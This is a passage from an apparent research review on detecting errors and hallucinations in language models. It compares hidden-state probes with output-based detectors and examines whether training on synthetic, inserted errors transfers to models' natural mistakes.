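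Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states, with more detailed labels and a different procedure. The first probe had rated a solution lost at one step as more likely to be correct than a near miss in 76% of pairs. The second did so in 40%. Which failures a probe misses therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on what the hidden states contain.

A probe's score also doesn't measure how much the hidden states add to the information available from the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a detector from the prompt, the answer's text, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, and by 0.039 for one model on multiple-choice questions.

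The recall task left little room for improvement. For one model, a detector given only the identifier the model had produced could reach an AUROC of 0.98. The same identifiers could appear in both training and test data, so a detector could do well by memorizing which ones were fake, but that wouldn't help with a fake identifier that was not in the training data.

### Making wrong answers for training

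Researchers can also manufacture errors for language models. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reviewed benchmarks for hallucination detection and described several ways to do this:

- Corrupt an answer. FAVA-Bench inserts controlled factual errors into text, while HaluEval generates false answers and filters them.
- Induce an error. PsiloQA withholds the context a model needs to answer a question, so the model writes the unsupported answer itself.
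- Vary the prompt. HaluEval-Wild selects real users' questions that are likely to cause failures, and FaithEval supplies inconsistent documents or ones that don't contain the answer.

Belikova and Rykov warn that good performance on synthetic errors may not transfer to natural ones. Translation researchers had already raised this concern. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes an early method that corrupted good sentences and had another model rebuild them into fluent but wrong ones. Researchers later argued that such errors differ fundamentally from those of real translation systems.

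There is little evidence that synthetic errors help probes. No study discussed here trains one probe with synthetic errors and another without them, then compares the two on natural errors of a new kind. The closest evidence comes from related tasks, and it is mixed.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes on synthetic arithmetic errors. They took 500 multi-step problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten. The probes distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC above 0.98, and they also detected types of error left out of training. But among the corrupted problems, they were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

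The training label probably explains much of this. It recorded whether the researchers had inserted an error, even if the model later recovered from it. ObsNet avoids this problem by comparing the main model's output with the correct answer after each attack. Researchers could likewise train a probe on corrupted arithmetic by labeling each example according to whether the model's final answer is correct.

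Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic and natural errors directly in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, but they trained models to correct themselves and didn't use a separate probe. They fine-tuned three small models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an announcement of the mistake and the correct step.

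The fine-tuned models then received unfinished solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were inserted, and others came from a version of the model fine-tuned only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the models announced a mistake, in per cent.

| Model and task | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100 | 78 |

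A lack of coverage doesn't explain the drop in multiplication. Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 synthetic errors at the same step. For Gemma, the synthetic errors included the exact natural error in 99% of cases, yet the fine-tuned model recognised only a fifth of natural errors.

One possible reason is that the model usually gives an inserted error a low probability, while a natural error is the step that a closely related model rated most likely. A model trained on inserted errors can learn to flag improbable steps, which works much less well on its own mistakes. Consistent with this, Qwen repeated the same error in 25% of the cases where it failed to correct a natural multiplication error.

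If this explanation is right, induced errors should make better training examples than corrupted answers, because the model writes them itself. But induced errors overrepresent whatever condition provoked them. For example, a model that lacks a document may make different errors from one that misreads it.

The most encouraging result comes from detectors that read text instead of hidden states. *HalluPeer* (2026) fine-tuned language models to find hallucinations that another model had inserted into scientific peer reviews. The detectors did almost as well on errors inserted by two other models, so they weren't relying heavily on one generator's style. *HalluPeer* then tested them on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 hallucinations. The best detector caught all 20, substantially more than models without this training.

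Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate. A detector that catches 86% of such errors would find all 20 about 5% of the time. The tested detector also had a false positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate is per review, it would mean roughly 250 false alarms, and only about one in 14 flagged reviews would contain a real hallucination. The test shows that training on synthetic errors can help find natural ones, but not whether training on the same number of natural errors would have worked better.
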